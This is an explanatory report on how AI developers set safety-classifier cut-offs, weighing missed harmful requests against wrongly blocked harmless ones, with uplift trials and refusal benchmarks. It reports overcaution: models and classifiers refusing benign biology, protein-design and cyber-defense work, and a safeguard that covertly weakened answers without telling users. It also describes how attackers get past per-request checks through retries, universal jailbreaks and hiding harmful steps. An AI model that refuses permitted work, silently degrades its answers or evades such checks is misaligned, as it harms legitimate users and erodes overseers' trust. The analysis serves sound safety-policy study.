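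The best argument for a budget is that a company weighing *B* against *H* has a motive to exaggerate *B*, because it bears *B* directly, through complaints and lost sales, while most of *H* falls on other people. Koessler and colleagues argue that ceilings set in advance help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, and help ensure that companies act on their own risk estimates.

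They also give arguments against relying on ceilings. AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and a ceiling creates an incentive to produce low estimates. A budget removes *B* from the calculation but still requires *H* and the base rate, and it is more sensitive to mistakes in them than the weighing rule is. In the example, overestimating *H* tenfold moves the cut-off by 0.77 under the weighing rule and by 0.97 under the budget.

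Checking that a classifier stays within its error limit becomes harder as the model improves. Tong and colleagues warn that adjusting a cut-off until the error rate looks right on test data doesn't reliably keep the true rate below the limit. With their general method, a developer needs at least 59 test examples that it didn't use for training to be 95% sure that the true rate is under 5%. By the same formula, a 6.7% limit on misses requires 44 harmful examples, and a 0.67% limit requires about 450. With only that many examples, the developer has to set the cut-off low enough to catch every one. The examples must also resemble what real attackers will send, and no formula can guarantee that.

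Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, ceilings should inform decisions without determining them, and that companies should use them mainly to help set capability thresholds. For a classifier, one reasonable compromise is to calculate a cut-off from the budget and another from the weighing rule, then use the lower one. In the example with harm ten times higher, that cut-off would come from the budget at a separation of 3 and from the weighing rule at 4. British nuclear regulation has a similar structure. Operators cannot use cost to justify a risk above one in 10,000, while a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, they must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard that takes cost into account.

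### Blocking a whole subject, or nothing

As harm rises, the weighing rule comes close to blocking everything. With harm 1,000 times higher and a separation of 3, the developer blocks 79% of harmless requests and loses about $1.72 billion per billion requests. Blocking every request would cost $2 billion, so using the classifier reduces the loss by only 14%, compared with 65% when harm is ten times higher.

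In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte show that this is a general problem. They compare classifiers with the better of two trivial rules, labelling every case positive or labelling every case negative. The classifier's advantage depends on the ratio between the two classes, after multiplying how common each class is by how harmful its errors are. When that ratio is even, a classifier with a 10% error rate removes 80% of the harm caused by the better trivial rule's errors. At about 10 to 1 it removes half, and at about 50 to 1 a quarter.

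Those figures assume bell curves, where a sufficiently extreme score is always enough evidence to classify a request. Extreme scores are weaker evidence when the distributions have fatter tails. In one of Drummond and Holte's examples, even the best possible classifier is no better than a trivial rule once the imbalance reaches about 8 to 1. For a safety classifier, this would mean that even the most innocent-looking request was too risky to answer, so the developer should block the whole subject.

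A question about a routine blood test is unlikely ever to be that risky, but a developer may have to block such questions anyway if its classifier can't yet tell them from dangerous ones. A classifier can recognize that a request is about biology much more easily than it can recognize what the person intends, so a developer can build a broad classifier sooner, and attackers may find it harder to fool. Fallback also makes a broad block less disruptive for users. Anthropic describes its first biology classifier for Fable 5 in roughly this way, as a very broad one that it could refine after release.

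When a developer starts from a near-total block, better separation can justify missing slightly *more* harmful requests. With harm 1,000 times higher, raising separation from 3 to 4 lets the developer cut the share of harmless requests blocked from 79% to 39%. The share of harmful requests missed rises from about 0.007% to 0.010%, but the total loss falls by more than 40%. The change might still exceed a strict risk budget because more harmful requests get through.

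At the opposite extreme, a classifier may not be worth running. If a miss in the original example cost $2,000 instead of $2 million, the best cut-off would be 3.8, and the classifier would miss 79% of harmful requests. It would save about $280,000 per billion requests, or 0.03 cents each. Running it could easily cost more than that. This probably applies to older, weaker models in subjects where they add little to what a search engine provides.

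### Projects that take many steps

Capability also changes how many requests an attacker needs to make. Suppose a weak model can supply only pieces of a dangerous project, so the attacker needs five separate answers. If the classifier checks each request independently and misses 6.7% of them, all five get through in about one in 740,000 projects.

A stronger model may be able to work as an agent, planning and carrying out the whole project from a single instruction. If that instruction faces only one check, about one project in 15 gets through, roughly 50,000 times the earlier rate of one in 740,000. The finished project may be no more harmful than before, but each miss does far more harm because there are no later checks to stop the project. To return to the earlier rate with a single check, the developer would have to lower the cut-off to about −1.7, which would block 95% of harmless requests.

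This comparison is too favorable to the weak model in at least two ways. A harmless project with five requests also faces five checks, and the classifier would wrongly stop about 29% of such projects at least once. Attackers can also retry, and with ten independent attempts at each step, their chance of completing all five steps rises from one in 740,000 to about one in 32.

The attacker's chances also improve if the classifier's errors are correlated, so that whatever gets one request through tends to get the others through too. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case. If 1% of attackers have a jailbreak that always works, about 1% of projects succeed, no matter how many checks there are. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks reflects both problems by scoring a jailbreak higher if it works for many different tasks and lower if it needs many retries.

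The comparison may also be too pessimistic about the agent, because a classifier can score the long record of plans, commands and results that an agent produces as it works, which contains more evidence than the first instruction. If the five steps in the example each gave independent evidence, scoring them together would raise the separation from 3 to about 6.7. The developer could then let through one harmful project in 740,000 while wrongly stopping about 2% of harmless projects instead of 29%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because evidence from steps in the same project overlaps.

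Drummond and Holte recommend this kind of change when harmful cases are rare. They suggest predicting failures for a whole railway car instead of a single wheel, and cite a fraud detection system that classified days of phone use instead of individual calls. An AI developer could do the same by setting one cut-off for the whole task.

A classifier that checks each action separately needs a much lower false-positive rate per check as tasks get longer. If it wrongly stopped 0.05% of harmless actions, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt nearly 10% of harmless tasks with 200 actions. Raising the cut-off would reduce those interruptions but would also make it easier for an attacker to hide one harmful action among 199 ordinary ones.

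## How is the harm a model adds measured?

*H*, the loss from letting a harmful request through, is usually smaller than the damage of the attack that might follow, because some attackers would succeed without the model. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is *s* with the model's answer and *a* with the best alternative, and a successful attack costs *L*. Then

*H* = (*s* − *a*) × *L*.

The gap between *s* and *a* is the model's *marginal uplift*. In the worked example, *H* was $2 million, as it would be if the model's help raised an attacker's chance of causing a $20 billion disaster from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

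Researchers can't ask people to carry out attacks, so they can't observe *s* or *a* directly. Instead they set a safer or partial version of the task, give some people the model and others only a *baseline* set of tools, and compare the results.

### Choosing a baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains how to make this comparison for open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet, so this alone doesn't show that the model adds risk. The baseline can be web search, closed models that people use through a developer's service, or a hypothetical case such as a more restricted release.

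One method starts with a specific threat and attacker. Researchers then assess the existing risk and defenses, the risk the model adds, and how easily defenders could respond, and they identify the assumptions behind their analysis. Of seven earlier studies of misuse, only one covered every step. The other six weren't enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

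Kapoor and colleagues applied the method themselves and judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because the models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce. Their cybersecurity judgment was about the models of early 2024, and they assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

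### Trials with written plans

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet. Another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. This is the right condition for estimating *H*, since *H* concerns requests that get through. Biodefense experts graded the plans.

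In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the internet group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet group's score. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level that would call for stronger safeguards. Opus 4 scored below that level, but Anthropic launched it with the stronger safeguards anyway.

The same results would have looked much less worrying with another model as the baseline. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, had already raised scores to about 1.5 times the internet baseline. Sonnet 4 raised scores by only about 11% over Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4 raised them by about 49% over Sonnet 4. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it might never measure a 2.8-fold improvement, however capable its models became.

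A plan's score also doesn't measure its chance of success. Everyone who used Opus 4 still made critical errors, so *s* could have stayed close to zero while the score more than doubled. The ratio has a ceiling that depends on the internet group's score. That group scored 25%, so perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4. If it had scored 40%, the maximum would have been 2.5, and no model could have reached the 2.8 threshold.

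In April 2026 Anthropic reported a harder test. Biologists with PhDs but no experience with weapons had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, each of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, and the ten with Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Under fallback, a developer needs this kind of comparison between two models. But in an earlier trial, ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, and with groups this small, a gap of one error could also be due to chance.

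Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test as relevant to *B* as to *H*. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If Mythos 5 can replace a scarce specialist, it can do so for people attacking crops as well as for people developing them. However, the test had only six teams, and none worked without the model.

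### Trials in a laboratory

A good plan may not help someone who can't keep cells alive in a dish. Biologists call this kind of skill *tacit knowledge*, because people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and found no sign that Claude helped. The groups with and without Claude both did surprisingly well, so tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many experts had thought, though the tasks were fairly basic.

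*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, run at Active Site, a nonprofit. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 without safety classifiers. For eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

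Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though a gap that size could plausibly be chance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

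The trial makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Because so few people completed the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing them. The low completion rate surprised forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 biology experts and people with strong forecasting records. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast completion rates were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

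The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The tasks explain at least part of the difference between the two studies. Better models probably don't, because several of the models were the same ones that the laboratory participants used. The laboratory participants rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

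Participants may also have used the AI badly. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, and in the laboratory 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker might learn to use the AI better. On the other hand, the laboratory participants had a stocked laboratory, while a real attacker would have to obtain materials. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. It recommends running one every six months, because companies release models too quickly for long trials to keep up. The 2025 trial's results came out in February 2026, only four months before Fable 5.

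### From a ratio to *H*

Most trials report a ratio, but *H* depends on a difference. If AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, the added risk is 42% of *a*, but no trial has measured *a* for a real attack. The next table uses the laboratory trial's estimate and the top of its range. It assumes the ratio applies to the whole attack and keeps the worked example's other numbers, including the $20 billion disaster.

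| Chance of success without the model | Uplift ratio | *H* | Score cut-off | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.42 | $840,000 | 1.79 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.62 | $3.2 million | 1.34 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.42 | $8,400 | 3.32 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.62 | $32,400 | 2.87 | 0.2% |

Moving from the trial's central estimate to its upper limit lowers the cut-off by 0.45. Changing *a* from one in 10,000 to one in a million raises it by 1.5. A larger trial would narrow the range for the ratio but would leave *a*, the more important number, unknown. At the bottom of the trial's range, the ratio is below 1, which would mean that the model hinders the attacker and blocking has no benefit.

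The ratio for a single task may also differ from the ratio for a whole attack. If an attack takes five steps and AI makes each one 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes almost six times as likely to succeed. There was no sign of this compounding in the laboratory trial, where the estimated ratio for completing all three core tasks was 1.32. But the trial had only nine successes in total, so compounding could easily have gone undetected.

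Anthropic acknowledges that its results are hard to convert into real-world risk, because it doesn't know how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and its tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. It also runs the two-day planning trial only on models that might need just its basic safeguards. Its most capable models get the stronger safeguards without the trial. Skipping the trial saves money when the question is whether a model needs a classifier, but choosing a cut-off requires an estimate of *H* for the most capable models too.

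### Measuring uplift in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, developers mostly test the model by itself, because it can often do the whole task without a person doing laboratory work. Mythos 5.1 scored well above Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests that Anthropic reports for it. These scores show a difference in ability between the two models, but not how much that difference would help an attacker, who may already have more software flaws than they can use.

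The draft scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July 2026 makes uplift part of the rating. Called the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale, it has four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different attack tasks it works for
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
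- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The sum of the four scores places the jailbreak in a band from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding scores works roughly like multiplying the underlying quantities. Capability gain corresponds most closely to *s* − *a*, while ease and discoverability mostly affect how many attackers get through. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the band, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

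Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have had a higher severity. A jailbreak that produced the same finding today would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Similarly, Fable 5's classifiers aim to block requests that would uncover flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic considers it lower-risk to find flaws that other models or tools can already find. It means to allow much of this use, though its safety margin still blocks a large share. The company argues that defenders gain more than attackers when somebody finds and reports a flaw, so it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix flaws that many models can already find. The classifiers also block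 Fable 5 from automatically writing exploits for the flaws.

This rule is hard to apply to a single request. "Check this code for security problems" reads the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts could spot. A classifier that reads the answer has more information, but it still has to estimate whether rival models could have found the same flaw. That changes with each release, so the rule can cover fewer flaws over time even if its wording stays the same.

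### When the alternatives improve

A model's *H* can fall after release even if its abilities stay the same, because attackers gain better alternatives. In the worked example, suppose that new, freely downloadable models give attackers 90% of the extra help that the guarded model would. *H* falls from $2 million to $200,000, and the best cut-off rises from 1.5 to 2.27, just as it would if harmful requests became ten times rarer. The developer should then accept missing 23% of harmful requests instead of 6.7%.

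Harmless users can switch to the free models too, which reduces *B*. If *B* halves, the cut-off rises only to 2.04. If *B* also falls by 90%, the cut-off doesn't move. So better alternatives justify loosening the threshold only when they help attackers more than they help the people the classifier blocks by mistake. That may often be true, because a programmer interrupted mid-task loses time even if another model could finish the work, while an attacker planning for months can easily change tools.

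It also matters whether the alternative is permanent. A developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. But a rival that runs its model as a service can tighten its safeguards later, which would raise *H* for everyone else again. A developer that loosened its cut-off because of a rival's service should be ready to reverse the change.

### When developers cite one another

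Suppose two companies offer equally capable models. If one has no safeguards, attackers blocked by the other can switch to it, so the other company's *H* is close to zero and under the formula it should stop blocking. Neither company then has a reason to start blocking again. But if both have strong safeguards, each has a high *H* and a good reason to keep them. Either situation can last, although the public is much safer when both companies have safeguards. A single careless release could move the industry out of that safer situation, even if every company applies the formula correctly.

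The baseline can also rise gradually even when no developer is careless. If each of ten successive releases made an attack 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the release before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution modest, but together the releases would have made an attack almost 14 times as likely to succeed.

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Small increases from one model to the next then add up instead of becoming part of the baseline. The company's cybersecurity scale instead uses whatever tools exist at the time of the assessment. The difference is defensible, since software makers can fix a known flaw within days, while Anthropic argues that robust defenses against biological weapons are hard to build.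 But a fixed baseline measures how far AI has raised the danger since that date, not how much harm one company can prevent by blocking a request today. If a free model already gives the same answer, blocking it hinders harmless users and stops almost nobody. Fixed baselines are also getting harder to test against. Hong and colleagues had to disable the AI summaries in search engines for their internet group, and four of its 76 members still reported using AI.

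Another remedy is to count a rival's model only to the extent that attackers can use it. An open model counts in full, since anyone can remove its safeguards, while a model behind a strong classifier counts only for the attackers who get past it. Two companies with strong safeguards then can't cite each other's models as a reason to loosen their own. This remedy fits the formula best, because *a* is the attacker's chance of success with tools they can actually get. But it requires an honest estimate of how well a rival's safeguards work, and a company that wants to loosen its own has a reason to assume that the rival's work badly. Anthropic's rule on finding flaws refers to what other "widely available models" can find and doesn't distinguish between guarded and unguarded ones.

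A developer can also set a limit on risk that doesn't depend on its rivals. In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses both *marginal* risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and *absolute* risk, which is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. In February 2026 it rated both "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons. It also recommends an absolute standard for the industry, under which each developer of leading models should be able to argue strongly that its products won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

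A cut-off based on absolute risk would assume that every other developer blocks the same requests, leaving a blocked attacker with no better option. That keeps *H* high and stops developers from sliding toward no safeguards, but it can burden one company's users with restrictions that attackers avoid by using another company's model. Comparisons with rivals' models still appear alongside the absolute ratings. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights, but said it did not consider this risk higher than for other models on the market.

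## What does wrongly blocking people cost?

The worked example used an illustrative $2 for *B*, the loss from blocking a harmless request, but real losses vary widely. One blocked user gets a slightly worse answer to a homework question, while another loses a day of research, leaves a security hole open or moves to a model with no safeguards. Some of these losses fall on people who never used the model.

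### What Fable 5 blocked in June 2026

Users began complaining about Fable 5's near-total block on biology within a day of its launch, when blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that Fable 5 switched Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at a Gates Foundation institute, to the weaker model at the start of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". An immunologist complained that the word "cancer" triggered the classifier. Other users filed bug reports about blocked requests involving a résumé for a security job and laboratory management software.

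Famulare concluded that the classifier was scoring background text that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends with every request, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). A user can't fix that by rewording the question.

In Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, security researchers describe similar blocks on reading a blog post, reviewing code and writing secure code. One of them, Matt Suiche, still thought it better to block too many people at launch and relax the safeguards later.

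*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test, gives a false-positive rate, which anecdotes can't. The tester used Claude Code to put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, all from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
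| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Claude Code's standard background text can't explain these blocks, because the mathematics questions passed through the same program. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but if the true block rate for high-school biology were below about 82%, the chance of all 15 being blocked would have been less than 5%.

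The zero for computer security is weak evidence about practical security work, because those questions tested textbook knowledge. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's questions on biology and cybersecurity.

### Per request, per session or per subject

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure and a 100% block rate for high-school biology can both be true, because the two rates may have different denominators. A developer can divide the number of blocks by all requests, by all sessions, or by the harmless requests in one subject.

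Suppose users hold a million sessions of 20 requests each. Biologists account for 2% of the sessions, and half of their requests are about biology. The classifier wrongly flags 40% of those biology requests, which is milder than the exam test found, and flags nothing else. It makes 80,000 mistakes, and the developer could describe them in any of these ways:

| Unit | Share affected |
|---|---|
| All requests | 0.4% |
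| All sessions | 2% |
| Biologists' requests | 20% |
| Harmless biology requests | 40% |
| Biologists' sessions | 99% |

The last figure is so high because a biologist's session contains ten biology requests, and the chance that all ten get through is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in certain sessions, fewer sessions are affected, but each of those has more wrongly flagged requests. The table counts only the flagged requests. A fallback can also send later turns to the weaker model, so that model would write more than 20% of the answers biologists receive.

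A separate Fable 5 safeguard, which limited help with developing advanced AI models, is a real example of this concentration. Claburn quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more requests than the average organization, so the true share is probably lower, but it could still be far above 0.03%.

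Comparing models also requires rates in the same units. Fable 5's rate was just under 5% of sessions, while Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges in their trial on Sonnet 4.5. If a typical session had 20 exchanges and each affected session had one flag, Fable 5's rate would be about 0.25% of exchanges, which is about five times the Sonnet 4.5 rate rather than a hundred times.

The total loss from wrongly blocking people is the number of harmless requests blocked in each subject times the average loss per block in that subject, added up across subjects. A per-session average across all users doesn't include either number.

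### What a weaker answer costs

Most people whose requests Fable 5 diverted still got an answer from a strong model, so they lost only the difference in quality between the two models. Anthropic made this argument at launch, calling a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Test results support it for ordinary questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports Vals AI's scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused, the pair scored 93.18% and ranked second. When each refusal counted as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th.

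The gap is larger on long practical tasks, which Agents' Last Exam tests. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it worked on alone. When the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, close to the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 scored alone on the whole test. This comparison is rough because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's head of product management, Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points above Opus 4.8 and other leading models.

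Outside testers had trouble measuring the gap. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus 4.8, and it published a blended score. Agents' Last Exam reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. Its testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work, because Claude Code noted each switch in a separate entry. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its secret questions.

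These obstacles affect the calculation as well as model rankings. With fallback, *B* and *H* both depend on the gap between the two models. The classifiers made Fable 5's biology abilities the hardest for outsiders to test, so outsiders have little independent evidence for either value.

The argument that blocked users lose little is right for most requests, but a few large losses can make up most of the total. If 990 of every 1,000 blocked users lose 10 cents each and the other ten are professionals who lose $100 each, the professionals bear about 91% of the cost. The argument also doesn't apply to API users who haven't set up a fallback.

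### Biology research and refusals

A refusal is especially damaging when software makes the request instead of a person. Biologists increasingly use language models to run chains of specialized programs that predict a protein's shape, design a new sequence and test it by simulation, and the whole chain stops if the model refuses one step.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured how often this might happen. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The benign version involved an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous microbe such as tuberculosis, and the dual-use version a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen. They gave each of the 141 prompts to each of the 19 models five times. They also used 15 plainly harmful requests to check whether each model would refuse when it should.

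| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Plainly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The Claude models cited safety policy in similar wording in nearly all of their refusals, which suggests that the refusals came from a filter around the model more than from the model's case-by-case judgment. On benign proteins, the Claude models refused about 10% of requests to predict a structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

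Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused 23 more of the test prompts than Opus 4.6 did, 21 of them benign. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the tightening did not improve harm detection, because the older models already refused every dual-use prompt. But none of the prompts disguised its purpose, so the test could have missed an improvement in stopping jailbreaks.

They rank Grok 4.20 best at telling the versions apart, using the same measure that Smits criticized for hiding a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. The measure treats a one-point rise in the rate of benign refusals as equal to a one-point rise in the rate of missed dual-use requests. A developer that considers misses far worse might prefer Opus 4.5. But refusing a dual-use prompt isn't always a success. One such prompt asked for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step toward an antidote.

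### Blocked defense is also a harm

In cybersecurity, the most useful defensive tasks are often those that look most like attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 real prompts from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave evasive help on 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off ways in), 34.3% for analyzing malicious software and zero for reading logs.

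The models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as prompts without them. They also refused students who explained that they had permission 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. When the researchers removed the explanations from the same prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the gap didn't arise mainly because students with harder tasks were more likely to explain themselves. The models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks.

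These refusals came from the models themselves, not from a separate classifier, and newer models may behave differently. The pattern still matters for classifiers, which have to separate the same two groups using similar text. It also matters for software agents that respond to break-ins. At the competition's refusal rates, and assuming refusals are independent, an agent would get through one malware analysis and one hardening task without a refusal only about 37% of the time.

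A defender who fails to repair a flaw leaves other people exposed to theft, blackmail or a hospital shutdown. The classifier exists to prevent these kinds of harm, so they belong in *B* at full weight. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports that the Firefox team used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it then fixed in one version of the browser. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped find 22, but the two searches may have differed in effort, so the ratio isn't a clean measure of the models. When a US order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that losing access could slow repairs. A classifier that blocks most security work would have a similar but milder effect.

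Preventing security fixes can change the best cut-off even if such fixes are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 blocked security requests would have led someone to fix a flaw that otherwise costs the public $1 million. This adds $100 to the average loss per block, so *B* rises from $2 to $102. With the worked example's other numbers unchanged, the best cut-off rises from 1.5 to 2.81, and the developer should accept missing 42% of harmful requests instead of 6.7%. Attackers are probably more common in security traffic than in traffic as a whole, which lowers the best cut-off. A base rate about 50 times higher would bring it back to 1.5.

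*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this trade-off explicit by rating each request on five things: how much it contributes to an attack, how much damage could follow, how technically complex it is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Most classifiers focus on the first two. The last two correspond roughly to *B* and to the share of requests that are harmless.

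### Users who leave or lose trust

Frustrated users can switch to another model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) suggests that they may lose little capability by switching. It describes a Prague company that reproduced some of Anthropic's cybersecurity results using a smaller, cheaper model with better supporting software. Switching can still harm the public. A biologist who leaves Claude for Mistral Large 3 will see almost no refusals, but so will an attacker, and Anthropic can no longer watch for misuse in that biologist's organization. We can't tell from the June complaints how many people left.

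Distrust can also spread well beyond the users a safeguard affects. The limits on AI development work touched only an estimated 0.03% of traffic, but Anthropic had designed them to weaken answers without telling the user. That gave everybody who works on AI a reason to doubt every answer, since they couldn't tell which ones had been weakened. Goldman reports that researchers who usually side with the company joined the protests. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologized within a day or so and promised to make the limits visible, which would let users know which answers to doubt.

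### Why better models make mistakes more expensive

Anthropic says its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand, one hour with the strongest model, and two with the fallback model. Refusing the scientist's request then adds nine hours to the task, and diverting it to the fallback adds one. With an earlier model that only halved the time, a refusal would have added five hours.

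This loss is limited for any one task, since no model can save more than the ten hours. But *B* keeps rising because better models take on longer tasks and do some things that weaker models can't do at all. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. When a classifier sends a question to Opus, a scientist looking for a new drug mechanism may miss an idea that the stronger model would have found, whereas a student asking about giraffes loses almost nothing. In August 2026, after the first round of loosening, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

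A developer can reduce this loss by using a better fallback model. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. But attackers caught by the classifier also get the better model.

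## What if the model's capabilities are uncertain?

The calculations so far used a single value for *H*. At release, a developer has only a range, often a wide one, but must still set the cut-off.

Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos 5. The company has one capability threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another for help with novel ones. A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the known-weapons threshold, though it wasn't certain the model had reached it. It judged the model to be below the novel-weapons threshold, but called this judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models.

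### Why testing leaves doubt

Proxy tasks, the safe stand-ins that developers use in tests, can't show for certain what a model could do in a real attack. In one of them, Mythos 5 predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus would still assemble into working shells, and it beat every other model Anthropic tried. Anthropic calls this test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator because a model that passes may still lack the dangerous capability, though failing would help rule that capability out.

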